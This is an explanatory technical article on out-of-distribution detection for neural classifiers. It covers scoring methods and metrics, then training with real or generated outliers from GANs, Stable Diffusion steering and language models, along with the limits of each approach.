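# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with generated outliers and label-smoothed embeddings: how the methods work and where they fail

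## What an out-of-distribution detector decides and how it is scored

A trained classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs for which none of those classes is correct. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same kind of data as the training set and its class is on the list. It is OOD if it is unlike the training data, which in practice usually means that its true class is not on the list. For example, a photograph of a car is OOD for a classifier of animals, and a detector should flag it before anybody acts on the animal label the classifier gives it.

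Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced the field's standard tests and its simplest detector in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They tested the detector on images, text and speech, though most later work uses images. Post-hoc detectors compute a score from an already trained network. Other methods change the training so that the score better separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, for instance by adding artificial outliers or reshaping the network's internal representations.

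### Why a classifier gives confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

A neural classifier turns an input $x$ into a vector of activations, layer by layer. The vector at an inner layer, usually the last one before the output, is the embedding $z(x)$. A final linear layer converts the embedding into one raw number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

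$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

These probabilities add up to one over the known classes, so none is left for the possibility that the input belongs to no known class. The exponential also turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. With two classes, a logit only 3 higher than the other gives a probability of 95%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted digit received an average probability of 91%.

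The network's architecture is part of the problem. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for networks that use ReLU activations, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives the probability of some class towards 100%. These networks are piecewise linear, and an input scaled far enough stays within one linear piece, where the gaps between logits grow without limit. The theorem does not apply directly to images because pixel values are bounded.

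For images, the training objective matters more. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that is trained on cats and dogs and is then shown an airplane. Training has strengthened whatever features distinguish cats from dogs. If the airplane has one of those features, the network can assign it to a class with high probability, although it looks like neither animal. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained on driving images that gave a moose a label with high confidence.

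A softmax classifier can show that an input lies between known classes, but it has no separate output for uncertainty that comes from a lack of relevant data. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) contrasts a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, for which training can produce a split probability, with a picture of clothing shown to the same network. Uncertainty about the digit is called aleatoric because it remains however much data one collects, while uncertainty about the clothing is the kind caused by missing data, called epistemic.

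Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, built a dataset to show how ambiguous inputs can be confused with out-of-distribution ones. They trained networks on a mixture of clean and deliberately ambiguous digits, then tested them on images of clothing. The entropy of the softmax output, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across classes, was high for the ambiguous digits, as it should be. For the clothing it took almost any value, and the same image could score low on one trained network and high on another. The density of training embeddings around an input did separate clothing from digits, but only in a network trained to roughly preserve distances between inputs. In two simpler architectures, the embeddings of digits and clothing overlapped.

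Softmax is still useful here. Pearce and colleagues point out that it reaches 75% to 99% on the usual measure of separation (AUROC, defined below), where guessing gives 50%. They trace this to two properties of trained networks. First, the class directions in the last layer spread out evenly, which leaves a lot of room near the boundaries between classes, where an unfamiliar input must fall for softmax to flag it. Second, the deeper layers filter out everything except class-specific features, so unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weak or oddly combined activations, which flatten the probabilities. The approach works worst when the ID data are themselves ambiguous. Li and colleagues took images containing objects of several classes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Scores based on logits separated these images from OOD photographs with an AUROC of only about 60%.

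### From a score to a decision

A detector computes one number for each input, the OOD score $S(x)$, and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. Under the convention in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the detector flags $x$ as OOD if $S(x) \ge \tau$ and accepts it as ID otherwise. The threshold is usually the value at which the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, so setting it requires no OOD data.

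Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the predicted class. A low MSP suggests an OOD input, so a minus sign turns it into an OOD score:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k(x)$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, which they compute from the logits before softmax normalises them:

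$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

Suppose a three-class network gives an input the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The MSP is 54.6/58.3, or 0.936, and the energy is −log 58.3, or −4.07. Adding 6 to every logit leaves the MSP at 0.936, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but lowers the energy to −10.07, because energy also depends on their overall level.

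That level can help distinguish OOD inputs from familiar ones. Liu and colleagues compare a photograph from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with an OOD image of a house number. The MSPs were nearly equal, at 1.0 and 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The logarithm of the MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit. For familiar inputs the energy tends to be low and the largest logit high, so adding them cancels part of the signal.

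Liu and colleagues also argue that the energy tracks the probability density of the inputs, but the ordinary classification loss alone does not guarantee this. Adding the same number to all of an input's logits changes its energy without changing the loss. Whether familiar inputs have lower energy should therefore be checked for each network.

A third score looks at the embedding. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean embedding $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, from the training data. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

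$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \,(z(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance rescales each direction by how much the training embeddings vary along it, so a deviation counts for more where they vary little. An input can therefore score as OOD when it lies far from every cluster, even if it also lies far from any boundary between classes, which is where softmax is most confident. (The k-NN radius, another distance score, measures how far away the k-th nearest training embedding is.)

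All distance scores depend on whether the network has learned features that distinguish the unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dog embeddings fell among the cat embeddings, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

### Measuring a detector

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises a detector over all possible thresholds. The curve plots the share of one group that the detector labels correctly against the share of the other group that it mislabels, as the threshold moves. The area beneath it has a simple reading: it is the probability that a randomly drawn OOD input has a higher OOD score than a randomly drawn ID input,

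$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(S(x_{\text{out}}) > S(x_{\text{in}})\big)$$

if one ignores ties. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation 100%.

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, measures a detector's performance at a single threshold, and lower values are better. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defines it as the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs.

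FPR95 and AUROC can disagree. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier against six OOD datasets. Replacing MSP with energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On house numbers alone, FPR95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6%, while AUROC got slightly worse. FPR95 is the more relevant measure for a detector that will run at the 95% threshold.

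The ranking of scores can also change from one task to another. Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network against house numbers and got an FPR95 of about 68% with MSP and about 45% with the plain Mahalanobis score. Adding a small perturbation to the inputs and combining several layers lowered the Mahalanobis result to under 4%. Du and colleagues compared the same two scores on object detection, where a network finds and names the objects in a picture. On one common pair of datasets, the Mahalanobis score wrongly accepted 96% of the OOD objects, while MSP wrongly accepted 71%.

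Papers differ on whether ID or OOD inputs count as positive, which changes what FPR95 measures. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD inputs as positive, as do Zhang and colleagues. Their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC is the same under either convention, but FPR95 figures computed under different conventions are not comparable.

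Neither AUROC nor FPR95 reflects how rare OOD inputs are in use. Du and colleagues' method reached an FPR95 of 47.5% on the object detection task just mentioned, the best of the methods they compared. Suppose a detector with that FPR95 receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. It accepts 95% of the 9,900 ID inputs and flags the other 495. It also accepts 47.5% of the OOD inputs and flags the other 52 or 53. Fewer than 10% of the about 548 flagged inputs are therefore OOD.

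A better FPR95 would not reduce the number of false alarms, because the 95% threshold fixes it. Even a detector with an FPR95 of zero would flag 495 ID inputs along with all 100 OOD inputs, so only 17% of its alarms would be correct. But if half of the 10,000 inputs were OOD, 91% of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

Hendrycks and Gimpel saw this difficulty and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the proportions of the two groups. Reporting it only helps if the test has realistic proportions. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used one OOD input for every five ID inputs, a much higher proportion of OOD inputs than in the example above.

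### Change of class and change of style

Semantic shift is the appearance of classes that were not in the training data. Covariate shift is a change in style, lighting or image quality that leaves the class the same. Most work on OOD detection tries to detect only semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues, for example, count a blurred photograph of a dog as ID for a classifier whose classes include dogs, since the right answer is still "dog".

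The same distinction helps to explain why some OOD inputs are harder to catch. *COOkeD* (2025) describes near-OOD data as differing from the training set only in class, and far-OOD data as also differing clearly in appearance. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues put photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, in the near group, and digits, textures and scenery in the far group. They found it hard to divide datasets by content for ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so they grouped them by how difficult they were to detect. "Near" can therefore mean similar to the training classes or hard to detect, depending on the benchmark.

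A detector that does well on far-OOD data may be responding mainly to style. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that a simple probabilistic model of low-level image statistics detected changes of style almost perfectly, and that leading detectors tended to mistake restyled ID images for OOD ones. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a harsher test, in which every ID image had changed in style and the OOD images differed only in class. Fourteen existing detectors scored between 49.8% and 69.0% AUROC, and the paper's proposed method scored about 80%. In a deployment where cameras or lighting change, detectors that respond mainly to style would flag many objects that the classifier could have named correctly.

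### Training on real outliers, and why they are hard to get

If ordinary training gives the network no reason to lower its confidence on unfamiliar inputs, an obvious remedy is to supply one. Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, adds a set of real outliers to the training data and pulls the network's output on them towards the uniform distribution, in which every class has probability $1/K$. For a classifier scored by MSP, the loss is

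$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the true class $y$ a high probability. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the model's output on an outlier $x'$. If the three-class input scored earlier, with probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, were an outlier, this term would be about 2.40. Its minimum is log 3, or about 1.10, which it reaches when the output is uniform. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms and was 0.5 in the image experiments.

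Fine-tuning on a broad collection of web images raised the average AUROC of MSP from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10, and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100, its 100-class counterpart. Exposure to outliers also improved detection of some outliers unlike those seen in training. For example, a house-number classifier exposed to natural photographs became better at flagging emojis.

Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets but not on handwritten digits, which look quite unlike the outliers used in training. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on ID images that had changed in style, presumably because the network had learned to spread its probabilities over a wide range of images. They also tried adding an extra class for outliers. A network trained this way to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outliers, recognised bottles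 and cans as OOD but did not recognise hamsters and mice as OOD, which are closer to the training classes.

The choice of outliers therefore matters, and good ones are hard to find. Liang and colleagues observe that the possible OOD inputs are endless, so no collection can cover them. Du and colleagues add that a sufficiently diverse set may be prohibitively hard to obtain, and that researchers must remove any images that belong to the training classes, since these would train the network to be less confident in correct answers. Overlap between training and test outliers is also a problem. Zhang and colleagues report that an earlier version of their benchmark had the same classes in both, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. Existing collections may also become unavailable. According to *FlowCon* (2024), 80 Million Tiny Images, the main source of outliers for this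 kind of training, has been withdrawn.

One response is to generate the outliers, either as complete inputs or, as Du and colleagues do, directly as embeddings. Another is to train the network without outliers so that familiar inputs form tight, well-separated clusters of embeddings. Label smoothing, a small change to the training targets, is among the simplest ways to do this.

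## Generating outlier images and texts

Outlier exposure can use generated outliers in place of real ones, but the method then has to determine where those outliers should lie. Image generators normally learn to imitate their training data, and a perfect imitation is not an outlier. Random noise is easy to produce but so unlike real inputs that a classifier learns little from it. The methods below therefore change a generator's objective or its inputs so that it produces images near the known classes but outside them. The early methods trained a small generator from scratch, while most since 2023 start from existing large text-to-image models.

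### Training a generator with the classifier

In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) used a toy problem to show why the location of outliers matters. They placed two classes of points in a square 100 units wide and trained a small network to classify them and give low-confidence predictions on 100 outliers. When they scattered the outliers over the whole square, the network remained overconfident in the areas around the two classes. When they confined the outliers to a central square 40 units wide, the network was confident only on the classes themselves, even though there were no outliers in the outer region. Adding more outliers would also have fixed the first network, but real images vary too much for this to work.

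To produce outliers close to real images, they trained three networks together. The classifier gives the probabilities $p$, a generator $G$ turns random noise into images $x'$, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. A generator and discriminator that train against each other form a generative adversarial network (GAN). The joint objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(x'))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ID}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G}\big[\log(1-D(x'))\big]$$

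where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights. The cross-entropy at the start keeps the classifier accurate and does not involve the generator. The KL divergence measures how far the classifier's output on a generated image is from the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$. It equals the outlier term of outlier exposure minus the constant $\log K$, so it reaches zero when the output is uniform.

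The classifier can lower this divergence by making a less confident prediction for the generated image, and the generator can lower it by producing an image that the classifier already labels with low confidence, away from the dense middle of every class. The two terms with $D$ are the ordinary GAN loss, which pushes the generator towards images that the discriminator rates as real. Balancing these two effects produces images at the low-density outer edge of the training data.

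Training repeatedly updates the discriminator, the generator and the classifier, in that order. According to *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019), $\beta$ controls how close the generated images lie to the edge of the training data. But $\beta$ also sets how strongly the loss penalises the classifier for confident answers, so adjusting the distance also changes the penalty.

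With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and photographs of scenes as the OOD data, the method reduced the FPR95 of MSP from 86.0% to 60.9%. With house numbers as the ID data, the FPR95 fell from 53.7% to 1.1%. Badly chosen real outliers did worse. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with house numbers as outliers rejected 99.8% of new house numbers but only 10.5% of the scenes, compared with 14.0% after ordinary training.

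Lee and colleagues chose $\beta$, the batch size and the learning rate using 1,000 images from each OOD test dataset, so these results depend somewhat on real outliers, even though the objective doesn't use them.

The method also did badly on harder data. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compares it with other methods on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Its AUROC was 67.0%, compared with 90.0% for plain MSP, and classification accuracy fell from 87.6% to 79.5%. It also scored below MSP on CIFAR-100.

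### Choosing a discriminator with real outliers

A GAN already contains a network that separates real data from imitations, and it might seem simplest to use that network as the detector. Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, explain why earlier attempts to do so had failed. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+p_G(x)}$$

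where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_G$ are the densities of the training data and the generated data. While the generator is still poor, this ratio is high on training data and low around it, as a detector requires. If the generator ever matches the training data perfectly, the ratio becomes one half on all of them and the discriminator is useless.

A good detector may therefore exist partway through training, but the GAN's own loss does not show when. Kong and Ramanan tried the last saved version of the discriminator and the one with the lowest training error, and neither worked. They then chose the version that best separated ID data from a validation set of real outliers, and this did work. Their full objective can also train on real outliers:

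$$\max_D\min_G\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\log D(x)] + \lambda_o\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}[\log(1-D(x))] + \lambda_G\,\mathbb{E}_{G}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

Kong and Ramanan call the version with $\lambda_o = 0$ OpenGAN-0. It uses no real outliers for training, but still uses them to choose the discriminator.

OpenGAN worked best when it used embeddings from an existing classifier instead of images. The generator then produces artificial embeddings, and the discriminator is a small network of about 2 MB. The experiments split datasets by class, for example training on the digits 0 to 5 and treating 6 to 9 as OOD. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, OpenGAN-0 reached an AUROC of 90.7% with embeddings and 79.5% with pixels, compared with 57.7% for MSP. On images of house numbers, it reached 98.8% with embeddings and 88.1% with pixels, the latter slightly below MSP's 88.6%.

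MSP uses no outliers, so OpenGAN may outperform it partly because OpenGAN has a validation set that includes them. Kong and Ramanan report that the results held up when the validation outliers came from a different source than the test outliers. OpenGAN therefore seems to need some real outliers, but not ones from the same source as the test outliers, which makes them much easier to obtain.

### Turning unusual embeddings into images

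A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion steer each step with a numerical encoding of a prompt. Stable Diffusion learned from 5 billion pairs of images and captions and can draw most things that have a name, but it is hard to write a prompt for "something just outside the class *hen*". Dream-OOD, the method of Du and colleagues, alters the encoding instead of the words:

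1. It trains an image encoder on the ID data so that the normalised embedding $z$ of each image points in the same direction as $T(y)$, the encoding of its class name. The loss is $-\log\big(e^{T(y)^\top z/t} / \sum_j e^{T(y_j)^\top z/t}\big)$ with temperature $t = 0.1$, which gathers each class into a tight cluster around its name.
2. It looks for training embeddings whose k-th nearest neighbour is far away, because these tend to lie at the edge of a cluster. Around each one it draws random points from a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, and it keeps the point with the largest k-NN distance.
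3. It puts this point into the prompt where the encoding of the class name would go, and Stable Diffusion turns the result into an image.

Du and colleagues made 1,000 such images per class, or 100,000 for ImageNet-100. They then trained a classifier, a ResNet-34, on the usual cross-entropy plus a loss that separates the two groups by their energy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}} = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\big[-\log(1-s(x'))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ID}}\big[-\log s(x)\big]$$

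Here $s(x)$ is the estimated probability that $x$ is ID, which a small extra network computes from the energy $E(x)$. An outlier with $s = 0.9$ adds 2.30 to the loss, while one with $s = 0.1$ adds 0.11. The detector also uses $s$ as its score at test time.

On CIFAR-100, the outliers raised the average AUROC from 76.5% with MSP to 90.2%. On ImageNet-100, the result was 92.0%, while ReAct, a post-hoc detector that clips unusually large activations, reached 91.6% without any outliers or retraining.

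The comparison with simpler ways of making images is more informative. One was to mix the encodings of two class names. The images still tended to be ID, although one might expect an object between the two classes, and training on them gave an AUROC of 90.8% on ImageNet-100. Another was to prompt Stable Diffusion with the names of the 900 ImageNet classes that ImageNet-100 leaves out. These images clearly showed other things, but the AUROC was only 87.8%, lower than MSP reached with no outliers.

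Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, identify a weakness in the first step of Dream-OOD. The image encoder and Stable Diffusion are separate models, so an embedding at the edge of a class for the encoder may not produce an image at the edge of that class when Stable Diffusion decodes it. Their method, NCIS, works directly with the encodings that steer Stable Diffusion. For each training image, it starts from the encoding of the class name and adjusts it for three iterations to improve the diffusion model's reconstruction of that image.

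The encodings of one class may form a curved shape that a Gaussian fits badly. NCIS therefore passes them through an invertible network that straightens the shape, so that some coordinates are close to zero for every member of the class. The network preserves volume, so it cannot make these coordinates small by shrinking everything to a point. NCIS then fits a Gaussian to each class in the straightened space, picks improbable points, maps them back to encodings and uses Stable Diffusion to generate images from them. The results include a leopard-print boot for the class *leopard* and a hamster made of green clay.

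With the same classifier and loss as Dream-OOD, NCIS reduced FPR95 from 40.3% to 10.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 38.8% to 33.9% on ImageNet-100. The non-linear network in the paper's title contributed little to this improvement. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-100, Doorenbos and colleagues found that the new encodings cut FPR95 from 29.5% to 20.2%, while replacing the linear model of each class with a non-linear one cut it further only to 18.6%. Changing how they resized the images had a larger effect than either, for reasons discussed below.

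*BOOD* (2025) uses the classifier's decision boundary to find the edge of a class. It moves the embedding of a training image in small steps that increase the classifier's loss until the predicted class changes, then takes a fixed number of further steps and decodes the result. An embedding that has left one class may simply have entered another, so the number of extra steps must be chosen carefully.

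### Steering the image with the classifier

All three methods choose an embedding first and use whatever image it produces. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *GOOD* that a small change in the embedding can cause a large and unpredictable change in the image. GOOD instead steers the image while Stable Diffusion generates it. At each step, GOOD feeds the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished image to the ID classifier and computes one of two gradients. Following the gradient of the energy makes the image less like the training data according to the classifier's logits, while following the gradient of the k-NN distance moves the image's embedding into an emptier region. GOOD adds a small step along the gradient before the diffusion model continues.

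The prompt still names a known class, so image generation starts near the ID data. Steering by energy tends to give abstract pictures with odd colours and materials. Steering by k-NN distance keeps the picture realistic but changes details, such as a hen's comb, feathers or claws. Gao and colleagues generated 23,000 images for ImageNet-100 and trained with the same type of loss as Dream-OOD.

The following averages all come from a ResNet-34 classifier, over four OOD datasets for ImageNet-100 and five for CIFAR-100.

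| Method | ImageNet-100, FPR95 / AUROC (%) | CIFAR-100, FPR95 / AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 48.1 / 90.0 | 80.2 / 76.5 |
| ReAct, no outliers | 41.2 / 91.6 | 77.5 / 78.9 |
| GAN of Lee and colleagues | 85.4 / 67.0 | 87.4 / 69.2 |
| Dream-OOD, Du and colleagues | 38.8 / 92.0 | 40.3 / 90.2 |
| *BOOD* | 35.4 / 92.4 | – |
| NCIS, Doorenbos and colleagues | 33.9 / 93.3 | 10.8 / 97.5 |
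| GOOD with energy score, Gao and colleagues | 30.8 / 92.8 | – |
| GOOD with combined score, Gao and colleagues | 17.7 / 96.3 | 19.5 / 94.7 |

GOOD's best result on ImageNet-100 owes more to its score than to its images. The combined score is a weighted average of the k-NN distance $D$ and the rescaled energy $\hat{E}$:

$$S(x) = w\,D(x) + (1-w)\,\hat{E}(x), \qquad w = 1 - e^{-a\,\mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{test}}\|q_{\text{ID}})}$$

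The weight $w$ depends on how much the k-NN distances of the whole test set, $q_{\text{test}}$, differ from those of held-out ID data, $q_{\text{ID}}$. A detector can compute $w$ only after collecting many test inputs, and $w$ helps most when a large share of those inputs are OOD. If only one input in a hundred were OOD, the two distributions would be nearly the same, $w$ would be close to zero, and the score would nearly equal the energy.

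The fairer comparison uses the energy score alone, and there GOOD has a lower FPR95 than NCIS but also a slightly lower AUROC. On CIFAR-100, NCIS does much better than even GOOD's combined score, although the CIFAR-100 results table in *GOOD* omits NCIS.

All of these methods take substantial computing time. Gao and colleagues report that Dream-OOD on ImageNet-100 takes 8.2 hours to train the image encoder, 10.1 hours to generate the images and 8.5 hours to train the classifier, while *BOOD* takes about 17 hours in total. NCIS needs about 13 hours on eight A100 processors just to find the encodings for CIFAR-100, though Doorenbos and colleagues found that using a fraction of the encodings works almost as well. Steering makes each GOOD image take 5.7 times as long to generate as an ordinary one, so its 23,000 images take as long as about 131,000 unsteered ones. That is somewhat more than Dream-OOD's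 100,000, but GOOD needs no separate encoder.

*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynOOD, a method that replaces the subject of a real photograph. SynOOD first uses LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, to list everything in the photograph except the main object. For a photograph of a panda, the list might contain bamboo, leaves, a railing and tourists. This list becomes the prompt for a version of Stable Diffusion that repaints existing images. SynOOD then measures the energy of the new image with a ResNet-50 and uses the gradient to adjust the noise that the repainting started from. After three rounds, the surroundings have replaced the panda, but the style and setting remain. In one example, lipsticks turned into flowers in the same arrangement.

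SynOOD also uses a different detector, which builds on CLIP and NegLabel. CLIP places images and texts in a common embedding space. NegLabel, an existing method, compares an image with the names of the ID classes and with about 11,000 other words. The score is the ID names' share of the total similarity. SynOOD fine-tunes a small layer on top of CLIP's image encoder using 50,000 generated images, each paired with a real one. It separately adjusts the embeddings of about half of the other words to bring them closer to the generated images.

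With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID data, SynOOD reduced NegLabel's average FPR95 from 25.4% to 14.3% on the same four OOD datasets, while adding less than 1% to the number of parameters. The paper reports this 11-point gain as its improvement over earlier work, but its results table includes a newer method, CSP, with an FPR95 of 17.5%, so the gain over CSP is about 3 points. A control experiment supports the use of repainted images. FPR95 was 21.9% when Li and colleagues replaced them with images that a text-to-image model generated directly from NegLabel's words.

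### How far from the training data an outlier should lie

*Bad-OOD* (ICLR 2026) examines this choice. Outliers that are too close to the training data overlap with it and confuse the classifier, while outliers that are too far away look unrealistic. Both kinds make detection worse. The paper's method generates many candidates, trains a second classifier to tell them from ID data, and calibrates that classifier's confidence. The most useful candidates were those with middling confidence, which look real but are visibly different from the training images.

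The other methods give similar evidence. In Dream-OOD, a variance $\sigma^2$ of 0.2, several times the best values, produced images too far from the classes to help draw a tight boundary. NCIS has a setting that controls how extreme its outliers are, and detection improved as they came closer to the training data, up to a point, then declined. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, in *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, consider outliers that are too far away the more common fault in existing diffusion methods.

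This is difficult to turn into a general rule because each method measures distance differently. Dream-OOD uses a variance in its encoder's space, BOOD counts steps past a decision boundary, and GOOD uses the strength of its steering. A good value for one method doesn't indicate a good value for another, and it may change with the dataset. GOOD generates images at 25 combinations of settings for energy and at seven strengths for k-NN distance, then trains on the whole range instead of a single value. This is probably safer when there are no real outliers to test a particular distance against.

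The usual tests are also poorly suited to the question. Outliers near the boundary should help most in detecting near-OOD inputs, but the four test datasets for ImageNet-100 contain wild species, two kinds of scenery and textures, which mostly look unlike the training classes. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) criticises this emphasis on dissimilar inputs and gives the example of testing an animal classifier on industrial objects.

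Li and colleagues tested SynOOD on near-OOD data from the OpenOOD benchmark, the kind of input its near-boundary images were meant to help with. AUROC rose only slightly, from 75.5% with NegLabel to 77.6% with SynOOD, and FPR95 was still 71.7%. Four detectors without generated outliers scored between 79.0% and 82.2% on the same data, but the comparison is uneven because their networks were trained on all of ImageNet, while SynOOD used only 50,000 ImageNet images.

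### What a pretrained generator adds

Dream-OOD and NCIS are usually compared with detectors that use only ID data, because they too don't require collecting outliers. But Stable Diffusion, which generates their outliers, was trained on billions of captioned images that almost certainly include plants, landscapes and most other subjects in the OOD test sets. The generated outliers therefore provide information about subjects outside the training classes that isn't available to MSP or ReAct.

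In an experiment in *GOOD*, Gao and colleagues trained a classifier on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and steered a small diffusion model away from those five. The generated images moved towards the other five classes. However, the diffusion model had been trained on all ten classes, so it could already generate images of the missing ones. A generator trained only on the classifier's five classes would have had to produce the others without having seen any examples.

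The poor result from the 900 other ImageNet names shows that access to other classes is not enough. The selection of outliers also matters, but the range of images the generator can produce limits what selection can achieve. On the textures dataset, Dream-OOD had an FPR95 of 54.0%, while NPOS, which generates embeddings and uses no image generator, had 9.0%. Gao and colleagues attribute the weakness of image-based methods on this dataset to Stable Diffusion, which rarely produces images with similar features. Doorenbos and colleagues expect the same difficulty in fields such as medical imaging, where Stable Diffusion's images are unlikely to be realistic.

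Whether the comparison is fair depends on its purpose. For someone who wants the best detector and may download any model, the source of the information does not matter. But that person could also download real photographs, so the obvious baseline is outlier exposure with a broad collection of real images. The main results tables for Dream-OOD, NCIS and GOOD do not include this baseline, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from placing outliers carefully and how much from having any varied set of realistic images.

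SynOOD's comparison with NegLabel is fairer in one respect, since both use CLIP and the same words. Lee and colleagues' GAN comes closest to using ID data alone, and it did far worse than MSP on ImageNet-100. That gap doesn't measure the value of outside knowledge either, because a small GAN also generates much worse images than Stable Diffusion.

### Generating texts

A language model can write outliers for a text classifier much as an image generator makes them for an image classifier, and the training loss can stay the same. The main difference is how to control the outliers' distance from the training data. Text consists of discrete symbols, so a gradient can't adjust it in small steps as it can an image's pixels. The simplest alternative to gradient steering is to describe the desired text in the prompt.

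Suppose a bank's classifier sorts messages into questions about cards, loans and accounts. Recipes and football reports would be far-OOD outliers and would probably teach it little. Questions about insurance, or complaints to a different kind of company, would be nearer. A question about insurance on a loan is a difficult case, because a careful reader might assign it to the loan class. If the outlier set contains many such messages, the classifier learns to give low confidence to legitimate questions.

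Text generators also add outside knowledge, because a general language model is trained on text about nearly every subject. The model's writing may have a recognisable style, however. If customers write short messages with spelling mistakes and the model writes tidy paragraphs, the classifier can separate the two by style rather than subject. One precaution is to have the same model rewrite some of the genuine messages and use the rewrites as ID examples, so that the classifier can't identify outliers by their style.

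### Checking a generated set

People can check generated images and texts before training on them. The most damaging fault is overlap with the ID classes, which is also a problem with real outliers. Even methods meant to prevent overlap can produce it. The GAN of Lee and colleagues was meant to generate outliers to a set of digits, but it still generated some recognisable digits. A fairly small random sample is enough for the check. If none of 300 randomly chosen images shows a known class, then the share of all generated images that do is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

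The person checking the images needs a rule for borderline cases. A hen with a distorted comb is arguably still a hen, and a green clay hamster might count as a hamster in an unusual style. If the detector should accept familiar objects in a new style, such images do not belong among the outliers. Including them could lower the classifier's accuracy on restyled ID images, as real outliers did in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

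Diversity is harder to judge by eye. GANs in particular can produce only a few kinds of image. More outliers usually help. Doorenbos and colleagues found that detection kept improving as they added outliers, though each further gain required a much larger increase in their number. But SynOOD got slightly worse beyond 50,000 images, which Li and colleagues attribute to the extra images altering more word embeddings. A practical check is to hold back a few real classes from training, then test whether the detector catches them and whether any generated outliers have embeddings near theirs. This check is useful only if the held-back classes don't influence any settings.

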